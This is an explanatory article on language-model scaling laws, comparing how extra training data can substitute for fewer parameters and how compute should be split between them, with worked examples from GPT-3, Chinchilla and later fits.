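# Can a smaller language model trained on more data match a larger one? Scaling laws for few-shot prompting and fine-tuning

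## What are being traded, and what does it mean for one model to match another?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It can produce an answer, a summary or working code by repeatedly choosing a likely piece and adding it to the passage. Developers can improve a model by giving it more adjustable numbers, which makes it larger, or by training it on more text. Either can partly replace the other. Researchers estimate how much using a *scaling law*, a formula they fit to the results of many training runs.

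People who build models care about this trade because a larger model keeps costing more after training ends. It needs more arithmetic for every word it produces, whereas extra training uses compute only once. A small model trained for longer could therefore replace a large one at a lower running cost if it performed as well. Researchers have measured performance in several ways, and a small model could match a large one on one measure but not on another.

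### Parameters and tokens

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which does many multiplications and additions. Its *parameters* are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them. Model size, written N, is the number of parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has about 175 billion parameters, along with seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million.

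Papers differ in which parameters they count. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, leave out the embeddings, which are tables that turn each word piece and its position into a list of numbers. The remaining parameters in a standard transformer total about 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the list that represents each word piece inside the model. For GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, that gives 174 billion, and the embeddings add little. For the 125-million-parameter version, with 12 layers and a width of 768, it gives 85 million, so about a third of the model's size depends on whether embeddings are counted. This makes it harder to fit a curve through small models and extend it to large ones.

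Text enters the model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In the training set that Kaplan and colleagues used, about 16 billion words became 23 billion tokens, or roughly 1.4 per word. D is the number of tokens a model processes in training, counting repeats. GPT-3's D is 300 billion. Its training covered English Wikipedia about 3.4 times but less than half of OpenAI's filtered web pages. The number of *unique tokens* counts repeated text only once.

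### Pretraining and loss

*Pretraining* is the first and most general stage of training. The model predicts each token in a text from the ones before it, and the training algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Because the text needs no labels, developers can use hundreds of billions of tokens of it.

The *loss* measures how bad a model's predictions are, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.3, and certainty gives zero. Researchers usually compute the loss on text held back from training, so that memorised passages do not artificially lower it.

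The loss cannot reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. A sentence that begins "She moved to" can continue in many ways, and no amount of training can teach a model which one will follow. The loss that even a perfect predictor would have is the *irreducible loss*, E. The rest is the *reducible loss*, the only part that more parameters or data can lower.

Two models' losses are comparable only when measured on the same text, split into the same tokens. A vocabulary of longer tokens leaves fewer predictions to make, but each is harder, so the average loss per token changes even if the model is no better or worse at English.

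### Training compute

*Training compute*, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so 2N operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, 4N. That makes 6N per token, and over D tokens:

C ≈ 6ND

By this rule, training GPT-3 took about 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.14 × 10²³ operations. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Brown and colleagues estimate that attention usually accounts for less than 10% of the total for the models they compare.

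C depends only on the product of N and D, so a model with 17.5 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens would use the same training compute as GPT-3. Its *tokens-per-parameter ratio*, D divided by N, would be about 170, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. It would also need a tenth as much compute to run, because running a model takes about 2N operations per token. For any fixed C, the *compute-optimal* split between N and D is the one that gives the lowest loss.

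Regulators also use compute, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat as a combined measure of parameters and data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, regardless of how the developer split that compute between parameters and data.

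### What a power law implies

Scaling laws are mostly *power laws*, in which one quantity falls as a fixed power of another, as in A/N^α, where A and the exponent α are constants that researchers estimate from data. Every doubling of N multiplies the result by the same factor, 2^−α.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the best-known scaling law and got exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for training tokens, so 0.35 is a useful round figure. With that exponent, doubling the parameters multiplies the quantity by 0.78, and a tenfold increase leaves 45% of it. Halving the quantity takes about seven times as many parameters.

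Suppose that a model's limited size adds 0.20 to its loss. Doubling N reduces that to 0.157, a second doubling to 0.123, and a third to 0.097. Every doubling lowers the loss, but by less than the one before. The first lowers it by 0.043 and the third by only 0.026, although the third adds four times as many parameters.

These percentages apply to one part of the reducible loss, not to the whole loss, which the usual formula gives as the sum of a constant E, a term that shrinks with N and another that shrinks with D. Older laws had a different form. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the entire loss, with no E, and reported an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, so doubling the parameters reduces the total loss by 5%. Because that exponent applies to the whole loss and the exponent of 0.35 applies to only part of it, the difference between them does not mean that parameters are nearly five times as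 valuable.

### One task done three ways

Users see whether the model does what they wanted, not its loss. There are different ways to get a pretrained model to do a task, and a small test called COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) illustrates them well. Each question gives a premise and two sentences, and the model must pick the sentence that is the likelier cause or effect. One premise is "My body cast a shadow over the grass", and the possible causes are that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut.

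In *zero-shot* use, the model gets the question without any solved examples. Brown and colleagues turned the premise into an unfinished sentence ending in "because" and compared the probabilities the model gave the two endings. The model answered correctly if it gave "the sun was rising" the higher probability per token. In other zero-shot tasks, the input also contains an instruction in plain English.

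*Few-shot prompting* puts some solved questions before the new one. The input might begin with a sentence saying that political violence broke out in a nation, so many citizens took refuge elsewhere. A few dozen more completed pairs would follow, and then the unfinished sentence about the shadow. GPT-3's input can hold 2,048 tokens, which is typically enough for 10 to 100 examples. Prompting does not change the pretrained parameters, so anything the model gains from the examples applies only to that input.

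*Fine-tuning* does change the parameters. COPA comes with 400 training questions, and a developer runs the model through them repeatedly, adjusting it each time toward the right answer, much as in pretraining. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) did this with Google's T5 models in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper that introduced them. They wrote each question as a line of text containing the premise, both choices and the word "cause" or "effect", and trained the model to reply "True" or "False" to indicate which choice was right. After fine-tuning, the model needs no examples in its input. But fine-tuning requires a further round of training and a labelled data set, which for many tasks runs to thousands of examples or more.

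Neither few-shot prompting nor fine-tuning has displaced the other. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe a growing role for learning at the moment of use, after a long period when the field concentrated on learning during training. Few-shot prompting is an early, simple case of learning at the moment of use.

### Senses of "match"

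With these terms in hand, the claim that a small model matches a large one can mean any of the following.

- *Equal pretraining loss:* both models predict ordinary text equally well on average.
- *Equal few-shot score:* both get the same share of task questions right when the same examples stand in the input.
- *Equal score after fine-tuning:* both do equally well on the task after further training on the same labelled data.

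Each kind of match has a strict version, in which the two models must have used equal training compute, and a lenient one, in which the small model may use as much text and compute as it needs. Suppose a model a tenth of the size of another needs 30 times as many tokens to catch up. Its training then takes three times the compute, so it matches the larger model in the lenient version but falls short in the strict one. A company that expects heavy use may still prefer the small model because it takes less compute to run. A forecaster who wants to know how well a model can perform with a given amount of training compute should not count it as a match.

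Two models can also match on one of the three measures and differ on another. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular task. Two models could have the same loss while one is better at spelling and names and the other at causes and effects, and only the second would do well on COPA. Few-shot scores also depend on how well a model uses the examples in its input, which might vary with size even where the loss does not. Fine-tuning might close the gap by supplying what the small model lacked, or widen it if the large model gets more out of the same 400 questions.

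Design differences complicate the comparison further. An *encoder-decoder* model such as T5 has two stacks of layers. In the encoder, each input token can draw on all the others. The decoder produces the output one token at a time, using the encoder's result. A *decoder-only* model such as GPT-3 has a single stack that treats input and output as one continuous text, in which each token can draw only on those before it.

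Raffel and colleagues point out that an encoder-decoder model and a decoder-only model cannot be equal in both parameters and compute. An encoder-decoder with 12 layers in each stack has about as many parameters as a decoder-only model with 24 layers. But each token passes through only one of the two stacks, so the model needs about as much compute as a decoder-only model with 12 layers. For the same reason, Brown and colleagues estimate T5's training compute at 3ND instead of 6ND. T5 was also pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text rather than to predict what comes next, so its pretraining loss can't be compared with a decoder-only model's, and the two can only be compared by their scores on tasks.

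### SuperGLUE, the common yardstick

From 2019 to 2021 that common ground was usually SuperGLUE, a set of eight English tests. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) assembled it in *SuperGLUE* after models had overtaken the human score on its predecessor, GLUE. COPA is one of the eight. In others, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, judges whether one sentence follows from another, or identifies what a pronoun refers to. The training sets range from 250 examples to about 101,000. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes GLUE and SuperGLUE as having become general markers of progress in the field.

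The overall score is the plain average of the eight task scores. Always giving the most common answer scores 47.1, and Wang and colleagues estimate human performance at 89.8, so the useful part of the scale is narrower than 0 to 100. Their rules allow any method that can produce answers, so GPT-3 and T5 can appear on the same list, but readers comparing them need to remember that GPT-3 was prompted and T5 was fine-tuned.

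SuperGLUE covers a limited part of what people now ask of models. It excludes subjects that need specialist knowledge and writing tasks that a computer could not grade reliably, so similar scores on it are weak evidence that two models would match on long documents or code.

Small gaps in SuperGLUE scores also mean little. COPA, one of its eight tasks, has 500 test questions, so the score of a model that gets 90% of them right has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of questions alone. On the 100 development questions, the standard error is 3 points. Averaging over the eight tasks reduces this error, but when Raffel and colleagues trained the same baseline model ten times from different random starting points, its average score still varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Two models that score half a point apart, each trained once, may well be equally good.

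## How much extra data makes up for fewer parameters?

If matching means equal pretraining loss, we can use a scaling law that gives loss in terms of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) to calculate how many tokens a smaller model needs to match a larger one. That number depends more on whether the larger model was trained on enough data than on how much smaller the other model is.

### The additive law

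The usual formula is the one that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to the losses of more than 400 models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The parameter term, A/N^α, is the loss added by having only N parameters, and it would remain even if training were perfect. The data term, B/D^β, is the loss added by stopping training after D tokens, which limits both how much text the model sees and how many times its parameters are updated.

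Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the data term depends on D alone, so it is the same for a small model as for a large one. This term represents the gap between a trained model and the best possible model of its size. The gap exists because training is cut short, and theory suggests that training algorithms of this kind close it at a rate that does not depend on the number of parameters. Later experiments cast doubt on the assumption.

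The original fitting program stopped too early, and the refitted law from Besiroglu and colleagues is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

### The line of equal loss and its floor

Let R be the reducible loss of the model to be matched, which is the sum of its parameter term and its data term. Any other pair of N and D that gives the same sum has the same predicted loss. Solving for D gives the *line of equal loss*:

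D = [B / (R − A/N^α)]^(1/β)

E has dropped out, so researchers who disagree about the irreducible loss can still agree on the trade.

The slope of the line is an exchange rate. Near any point on it, removing 1% of the parameters requires about s% more tokens, where

s = (α × parameter term) / (β × data term)

Training compute is proportional to N times D, so a slightly smaller model uses less compute when s is below 1 and more when s is above 1. At s = 1, the model is compute-optimal, because making it slightly smaller or larger doesn't reduce compute.

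As N shrinks, the parameter term grows and uses up more of R, which leaves less room for the data term. Eventually the parameter term alone equals R. The data term would then have to be zero, which takes infinitely many tokens. That happens at

N_min = (A/R)^(1/α)

Below this floor no amount of data reaches the target, because extra tokens shrink only the data term.

For a compute-optimal target the floor is a fixed fraction of the target's size. Setting s = 1 makes the data term equal to α/β times the parameter term, so R = (1 + α/β) × A/N^α. At the floor, A/N_min^α has to equal this R. Dividing one by the other gives

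N_min/N = (1 + α/β)^(−1/α)

The refitted exponents give 0.146, or about one seventh. The formula doesn't include A, B or the amount of compute, so the fraction is the same for compute-optimal models of any size.

The extra data needed becomes impractical well before a model shrinks to the floor. The blog Educating Silicon calculated from the refitted law that a model with half the parameters of a compute-optimal one needs 2.5 times the tokens, and one with a fifth of them needs 77 times. At 15% of the size, just above the floor, the multiple is about 4 million. De Vries's earlier *Go smol or go home* used the original constants to estimate a practical limit. It put the "critical model size" at around 30% of the compute-optimal size, where training takes twice the compute. With the refitted constants, compute doubles at about 34%.

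Extra parameters can't fully replace data either. Under the additive law, even an infinitely large model needs about 14% of the tokens that a compute-optimal model uses to reach the same loss.

### A model of GPT-3's shape

A model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the same numbers as GPT-3, has a parameter term of 0.059 and a data term of 0.132, so R is 0.191 and the predicted loss is about 2.01. This assumes that DeepMind trained the model on its own data, because the constants come from DeepMind's runs, so it is not a prediction for the real GPT-3.

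If the model is ten times smaller, the parameter term grows by a factor of 10^0.3478, or 2.23, to 0.132. To keep the loss the same, the data term must fall to 0.059, 45% of its original value. The data term falls slowly as D grows, so this takes (1/0.45)^(1/0.3658), or about 9 times as many tokens. The formula therefore predicts that a model with 17.5 billion parameters trained on 2.7 trillion tokens will match the loss of one with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 11% less training compute.

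A model a twentieth of the size has a parameter term of 0.168, which leaves only 0.023 for the data term if it is to match the larger model's loss. Getting the data term that low takes 114 times as many tokens, or 34 trillion, and nearly six times the compute. Below about 6 billion parameters, no amount of extra data would be enough to match the larger model.

### A model of Chinchilla's shape

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their analysis by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model size and amount of data, the parameter term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075, giving a predicted loss of about 1.97. To match this loss, a model half the size needs 2.6 times as many tokens, and a model a quarter of the size needs 21 times as many. No amount of data is predicted to be enough for a model with fewer than 10.7 billion parameters, which rules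 out one a tenth of Chinchilla's size. However, a model a tenth of GPT-3's size can match GPT-3's predicted loss with less training compute.

| Model to match | Smaller model | Tokens needed | Multiple of tokens | Multiple of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's shape | 87.5 billion (1/2) | 430 billion | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3's shape | 43.8 billion (1/4) | 730 billion | 2.4 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3's shape | 17.5 billion (1/10) | 2.7 trillion | 8.9 | 0.89 |
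| GPT-3's shape | 8.8 billion (1/20) | 34 trillion | 114 | 5.7 |
| Chinchilla's shape | 35 billion (1/2) | 3.6 trillion | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Chinchilla's shape | 17.5 billion (1/4) | 29 trillion | 21 | 5.2 |
| Chinchilla's shape | 14 billion (1/5) | 137 trillion | 98 | 20 |

A smaller model can match GPT-3's loss with less compute because GPT-3 was trained on little data for its size. It had 1.7 tokens per parameter, and more than two thirds of its reducible loss comes from the data term. Training on more text reduces that term, which offsets the loss added by removing parameters. The exchange rate s starts at 0.43, so removing the first 1% of parameters requires only about 0.43% more tokens. The model that matches GPT-3's loss with the least compute has about 41 billion parameters and uses 39% less compute than GPT-3. Shrinking the model further reduces that saving.

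Chinchilla can't be made smaller without using more compute to reach the same loss, because its two terms are nearly equal and s is already 1.03. Each further cut in size also needs a proportionally larger increase in data.

In the table, a model with 17.5 billion parameters needs 2.7 trillion tokens to match the loss of a model with GPT-3's parameter and token counts, and 29 trillion to match one with Chinchilla's. The second target loss is only 0.035 lower, but a small model close to the lowest loss it can reach needs far more data for each small improvement.

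These figures are predictions for one data set and one way of training. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that a fit's constants depend on the family of architectures, the distribution of the training text and the training recipe. Both examples also extrapolate beyond the fitted runs, whose largest model had about 16 billion parameters. Different constants can change the estimates greatly. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original values, estimated from largely the same runs, a model a twentieth of GPT-3's size would need 11 times the tokens to catch up instead of 114, and the floor would be near 2 billion parameters instead of 6 billion. The estimate for a model a tenth of GPT-3's size changes much less, from 9 times the tokens to about 4.

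### What the additive form gets wrong

According to the additive law, training on 600 billion tokens instead of 300 billion lowers the loss by 0.030 whether the model has 100 million parameters or 100 billion. This is hard to believe, because a very small model, unlike a large one, should run out of capacity to use the extra text.

In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models at the Chinese company StepFun, with each model size and token count about 1.4 times the previous one. How much the loss fell with each increase in tokens depended systematically on model size. The additive law fitted mid-sized models best and was less accurate toward both ends of the size range.

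Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested the assumption directly in *Skaling*. Any law that adds a function of N to a function of D has a *mixed derivative* of zero, meaning that the benefit of a little more data does not change as the model grows. They estimated this derivative from the StepFun runs by fitting small curved surfaces to neighbouring points, without assuming any scaling law. It was nonzero across the whole grid and mostly negative, which means that extra data generally lowers the loss more in a larger model. The slopes that compare the benefit of data across model sizes, or the benefit of size across amounts of data, are small, so the two terms can look separate at first.

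This explains the additive law's errors. The law is accurate in the middle of a grid but wrong at the corners, where a model has far too little or far too much data for its size. These are the cases that matter when asking whether a small model trained on a lot of text can match a large one.

### Kaplan's form and the Skaling form

The older law of Kaplan and colleagues did tie the two quantities together:

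L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

Kaplan and colleagues fitted α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103, along with the constants N_c and D_c. The outer power makes the benefit of data depend on N. But the formula has no E, and it fixes the power of D inside the brackets at 1. Kaplan and colleagues also define D differently, as the number of tokens in the data set, and they train until the loss on held-out text stops falling.

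Videau and colleagues combine the two laws in what they call the Skaling law:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the additive law. With k between 0 and 1, the same reduction in the data term lowers the loss more when the parameter term is small, as in the StepFun runs. Kaplan and colleagues mentioned a similar formula in a footnote in 2020, but did not use it because it needed another constant and did not fit their expectation about how overfitting shrinks as the data set grows.

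A more obvious fix would keep the additive law and add a third term containing both N and D. This term has to be negative to make data more valuable to large models, but it then shrinks toward zero as N grows, which raises the predicted loss. For a large model with little data, the formula can therefore predict that more parameters make the model worse. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) considered such a term for their own runs in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* and dropped it for this reason.

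### How well the new form predicts

Videau and colleagues compared the laws on two grids of training runs. The StepFun grid has 404 combinations of model size and amount of data, with models from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Meta's own grid has 134 combinations, with models from 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters. They fitted each law to part of a grid and used it to predict runs left out of the fit. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the loss.

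| Runs to predict | StepFun grid, additive | StepFun grid, Skaling | Meta grid, additive | Meta grid, Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More tokens | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Beyond the grid in both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

These small percentages matter because an error of 1.5% on a loss of 2 is 0.03, which is as much as the additive law predicts the loss would fall from doubling GPT-3's tokens. The last row includes only seven runs for StepFun and three for Meta, and the difference in the StepFun result is within the noise.

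A harder test fitted the laws only to the low-compute edges of each grid, where small models train on many tokens and larger models train on few. None of these runs pairs a large model with many tokens, so a law must combine N and D correctly to predict the runs that do. On Meta's grid, the additive law's predictions for those runs were off by 14.6%, and the Skaling law's by 1.2%.

In a separate test, Ajroldi and colleagues trained models of 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens for OpenEuroLLM, a European project. They fitted the additive law and the Skaling law without the largest size, then used each to predict that size's loss. The typical error was 0.0174 with the additive law and 0.0056 with the Skaling law. Their estimate of k was 0.41, the same as Videau and colleagues' estimate for the StepFun grid.

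The exact formula is uncertain. Li and colleagues had already proposed a law with nine constants, in which the data term's size and exponent both vary with N. In their own tests, it predicted larger runs with an average error of 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the additive law. Videau and colleagues could not get it to perform nearly as well, even with the original fitting procedure, but acknowledge that it may be harder to fit.

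Part of the additive law's error is also unrelated to the link between N and D. When Videau and colleagues fitted the laws to differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels E, the additive law's error on the largest StepFun runs fell from 2.46% to 0.79%, lower than the Skaling law's error with either method. On Meta's grid, the same change helped much less, and the additive law's error remained far higher than the Skaling law's.

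The strength of the link also varies. For models trained on computer code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90. For DeepMind's original runs it was 0.77, and the two laws predicted about equally well. The runs behind the GPT-3 and Chinchilla examples therefore neither refute the additive law nor confirm it over its rival. Videau and colleagues suspect that training recipes explain some of the variation in k, since badly chosen settings could hide the interaction.

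### Why k does not change the trade

Changing the law might seem to require a new derivation of the line of equal loss, but it does not. If two models have the same loss under the Skaling law, then

(A/N₁^α + B/D₁^β)^k = (A/N₂^α + B/D₂^β)^k

and taking the k-th root of both sides removes k. What remains is the additive law's condition. The formulas for the line, the exchange rate and the floor all carry over, including the fraction (1 + α/β)^(−1/α).

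The constants do not carry over. Fitting k along with everything else changes A, B, α and β, and those changes move the answer. For a compute-optimal target, the token multiples depend only on α and β, so the published exponents are enough to compare the laws:

| Runs | Law | α | β | Tokens for half the size | Tokens for a quarter | Floor, as share of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, refitted | Additive | 0.348 | 0.366 | 2.5× | 18× | 15% |
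| StepFun | Additive | 0.27 | 0.24 | 2.3× | 9× | 6% |
| StepFun | Skaling | 0.32 | 0.39 | 2.5× | 19× | 15% |
| Meta | Additive | 0.34 | 0.31 | 2.4× | 13× | 11% |
| Meta | Skaling | 0.73 | 0.63 | 3.8× | Out of reach | 35% |
| OpenEuroLLM | Additive | 0.281 | 0.253 | 2.3× | 9× | 7% |
| OpenEuroLLM | Skaling | 0.491 | 0.350 | 2.6× | 30× | 17% |

In all three data sets with both fits, small models are worse substitutes for large ones under the Skaling law than under the additive law. The interaction should have this effect, because if small models gain less from extra text than the additive law assumes, they need more of it to catch up. The floor on model size at least doubles in each data set, and on Meta's runs it rises from about a ninth of the target's size to about a third.

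The floor is also the least certain number in the table, because no one can train on unlimited data. The evidence for it comes from small models whose progress slows. Researchers have observed this slowdown in Meta's smallest model, which trained on 316 billion tokens, or about 2,400 per parameter. For a model with tens of billions of parameters, the slowdown is still an extrapolation.

Across four sets of training runs and two scaling laws, a model half the size of a compute-optimal one needs 2.3 to 3.8 times the tokens to match it, and so 1.2 to 1.9 times the training compute. The estimates for a model a quarter of the size vary much more, from 9 times the tokens to no amount being enough.

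## With a fixed training budget, is it better to add parameters or data?

A laboratory planning a large training run usually knows its compute budget first, because it knows how many chips it will have and for how long. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised spending most of any increase in compute on parameters, but in 2022, researchers at DeepMind advised splitting it about equally between parameters and tokens. Later work supports the roughly equal split and explains most of OpenAI's error.

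The dispute is over the value of one exponent, a. If the best model size grows as C^a, where C is the training compute, the best number of tokens grows as C^(1−a), because the product of the two is proportional to C. With a = 0.5, ten times the compute means parameters and tokens should each grow by a factor of 3.2. With OpenAI's estimate of 0.73, parameters should grow by a factor of 5.4 and tokens by only 1.9.

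### Why OpenAI favoured large models

Kaplan and colleagues worked out a from the speed at which models learn. They trained most of their models for 250,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters after the model has processed a batch of text. They then fitted a formula to the falling loss:

L = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

S is the number of steps, adjusted for batch size. The first term is the loss that a model of size N would reach if training never stopped, and the second is the extra loss that more steps could remove. Doubling the steps cuts the second term by 41%, whereas doubling the parameters cuts the first by only 5%. A model therefore gets near its final loss fairly early, and later steps reduce it little. According to the formula, the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train a large model and stop while its loss is still about 10% above the final level.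 Compared with the usual practice of training to within about 2% of that level, Kaplan and colleagues' approach used 2.7 times as many parameters and 65% less compute to reach the same loss.

Most of the growth in data comes from larger batches. These become efficient as the loss falls, so the best batch size grows with compute as C^0.24, while the number of steps grows only as C^0.03. Tokens are batch size times steps, so they grow as C^0.27, which leaves C^0.73 for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues rounded this to 5 times the parameters and 2 times the tokens for ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues later gave the same advice as 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens.

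"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also reported a contradiction in its own predictions. If data grew as slowly as the paper recommended, then at around a trillion parameters the predicted loss would fall below what the amount of training text should allow. The paper concluded that its laws must break down by that point, and conjectured that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. A wrong exponent for data growth is a better explanation, because the contradiction largely disappears if tokens grow as fast as parameters.

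Developers followed the advice anyway. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all three trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

### DeepMind's three estimates

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways from their 400-odd training runs.

The first method uses whole training curves. Each model size, from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, was trained four times, with planned lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the run with the lowest loss supplied a data point, consisting of its model size and the number of tokens it had processed so far. Fitting a power law to those points gave a = 0.50.

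In the second method, they fixed nine training budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and at each one trained models of many sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. At each budget, the final loss is lowest at an intermediate model size, because smaller models lack capacity and larger ones are trained on too little text. They fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took its lowest point as the best size. A power law fitted to the nine best sizes, as a function of budget, has an exponent of a = 0.49.

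In the third method, they fitted the additive loss formula to all the final losses and derived the best split by algebra:

a = β / (α + β)

Here α and β are the exponents for parameters and data. The best split keeps the parameter term and the data term in a fixed proportion, so if one term shrinks more slowly as its input grows, that input has to grow more. A low α therefore means more of the budget should go to parameters. The fit gave a = 0.46.

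| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Best size for Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 500 to 800 billion |

The last figure comes from extending Kaplan's formula to Gopher's training budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, and its range depends on the batch size. At that budget, the two groups' estimates of the best model size differ by roughly a factor of ten.

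The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these results. By the first method, a model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with 175 billion on 3.7 trillion. GPT-3 was trained on about a twelfth of that last amount.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

DeepMind had already trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens, so Hoffmann and colleagues could test the prediction directly. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

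Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It averaged 65.1% on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some individual tests. RACE-h tests reading comprehension, Natural Questions and TriviaQA test recall of facts, and HellaSwag and PIQA test common sense.

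| Test | Solved examples in the prompt | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5 | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| RACE-h | Few | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Natural Questions | 0 | 10.1 | 16.6 |
| Natural Questions | 64 | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA | 0 | 52.8 | 67.0 |
| TriviaQA | 64 | 61.3 | 72.3 |
| HellaSwag | 0 | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA | 0 | 81.8 | 81.8 |

These gains look large next to the difference in loss. Under the refitted additive law, Chinchilla's loss is only 0.026, or about 1%, below Gopher's. But so little of the loss is reducible that lowering it by 0.026 takes a lot of compute. By the same law, a run that divided its compute well between parameters and data could have matched Gopher's loss with half of Gopher's compute.

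The smaller model, Chinchilla, also seems to benefit about as much from prompt examples as the larger one, Gopher. Going from no examples to 64 raised Gopher's score on Natural Questions by 18.1 points and Chinchilla's by 18.9. On TriviaQA, Gopher gained more, but it started 14 points lower and remained behind.

Chinchilla also had a better training algorithm than Gopher, a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens and a different mix of the same data sources, so some of its lead may have nothing to do with size. It was also trained on four times as much text, which made it more likely to have seen test material. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave less weight to tests of plain text prediction and more to MMLU and BIG-bench, where they worried less about leaks. They also compared only one pair of large models, with no large runs at sizes in between. Still, a change of tokenizer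 can't easily explain a gap of 7 to 10 points across dozens of tasks.

A good split between parameters and data can't make up for a large enough gap in compute, though. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, but it used about five times as much compute as Chinchilla and outperformed it.

### Where the first estimate went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The *learning rate* sets how far each step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from near zero at the start (warm-up) and then lower it gradually, which helps the model reach a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all runs, lasting about 131 billion tokens, and treated losses measured partway through as results for shorter runs. This made short runs look worse than they should have, because a model stopped after 10 billion tokens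 had barely begun to lower its learning rate and so had a higher loss than a run planned for that length would have reached.

The effect is real but explains little of the disagreement. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) first reproduced OpenAI's result and then corrected one thing at a time. They used over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two web-text datasets. They started from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size.

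| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Final layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The largest correction is to include the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out when they counted parameters and compute. This omission understates compute by about 10% for the larger models in this experiment but about 90% for the smallest.

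Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was at least as long as the best training run for the smallest budgets. Small models therefore had to train on more text than they needed just to finish warm-up. This inflated the best number of tokens for those budgets, so the number seemed to grow slowly as compute increased. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

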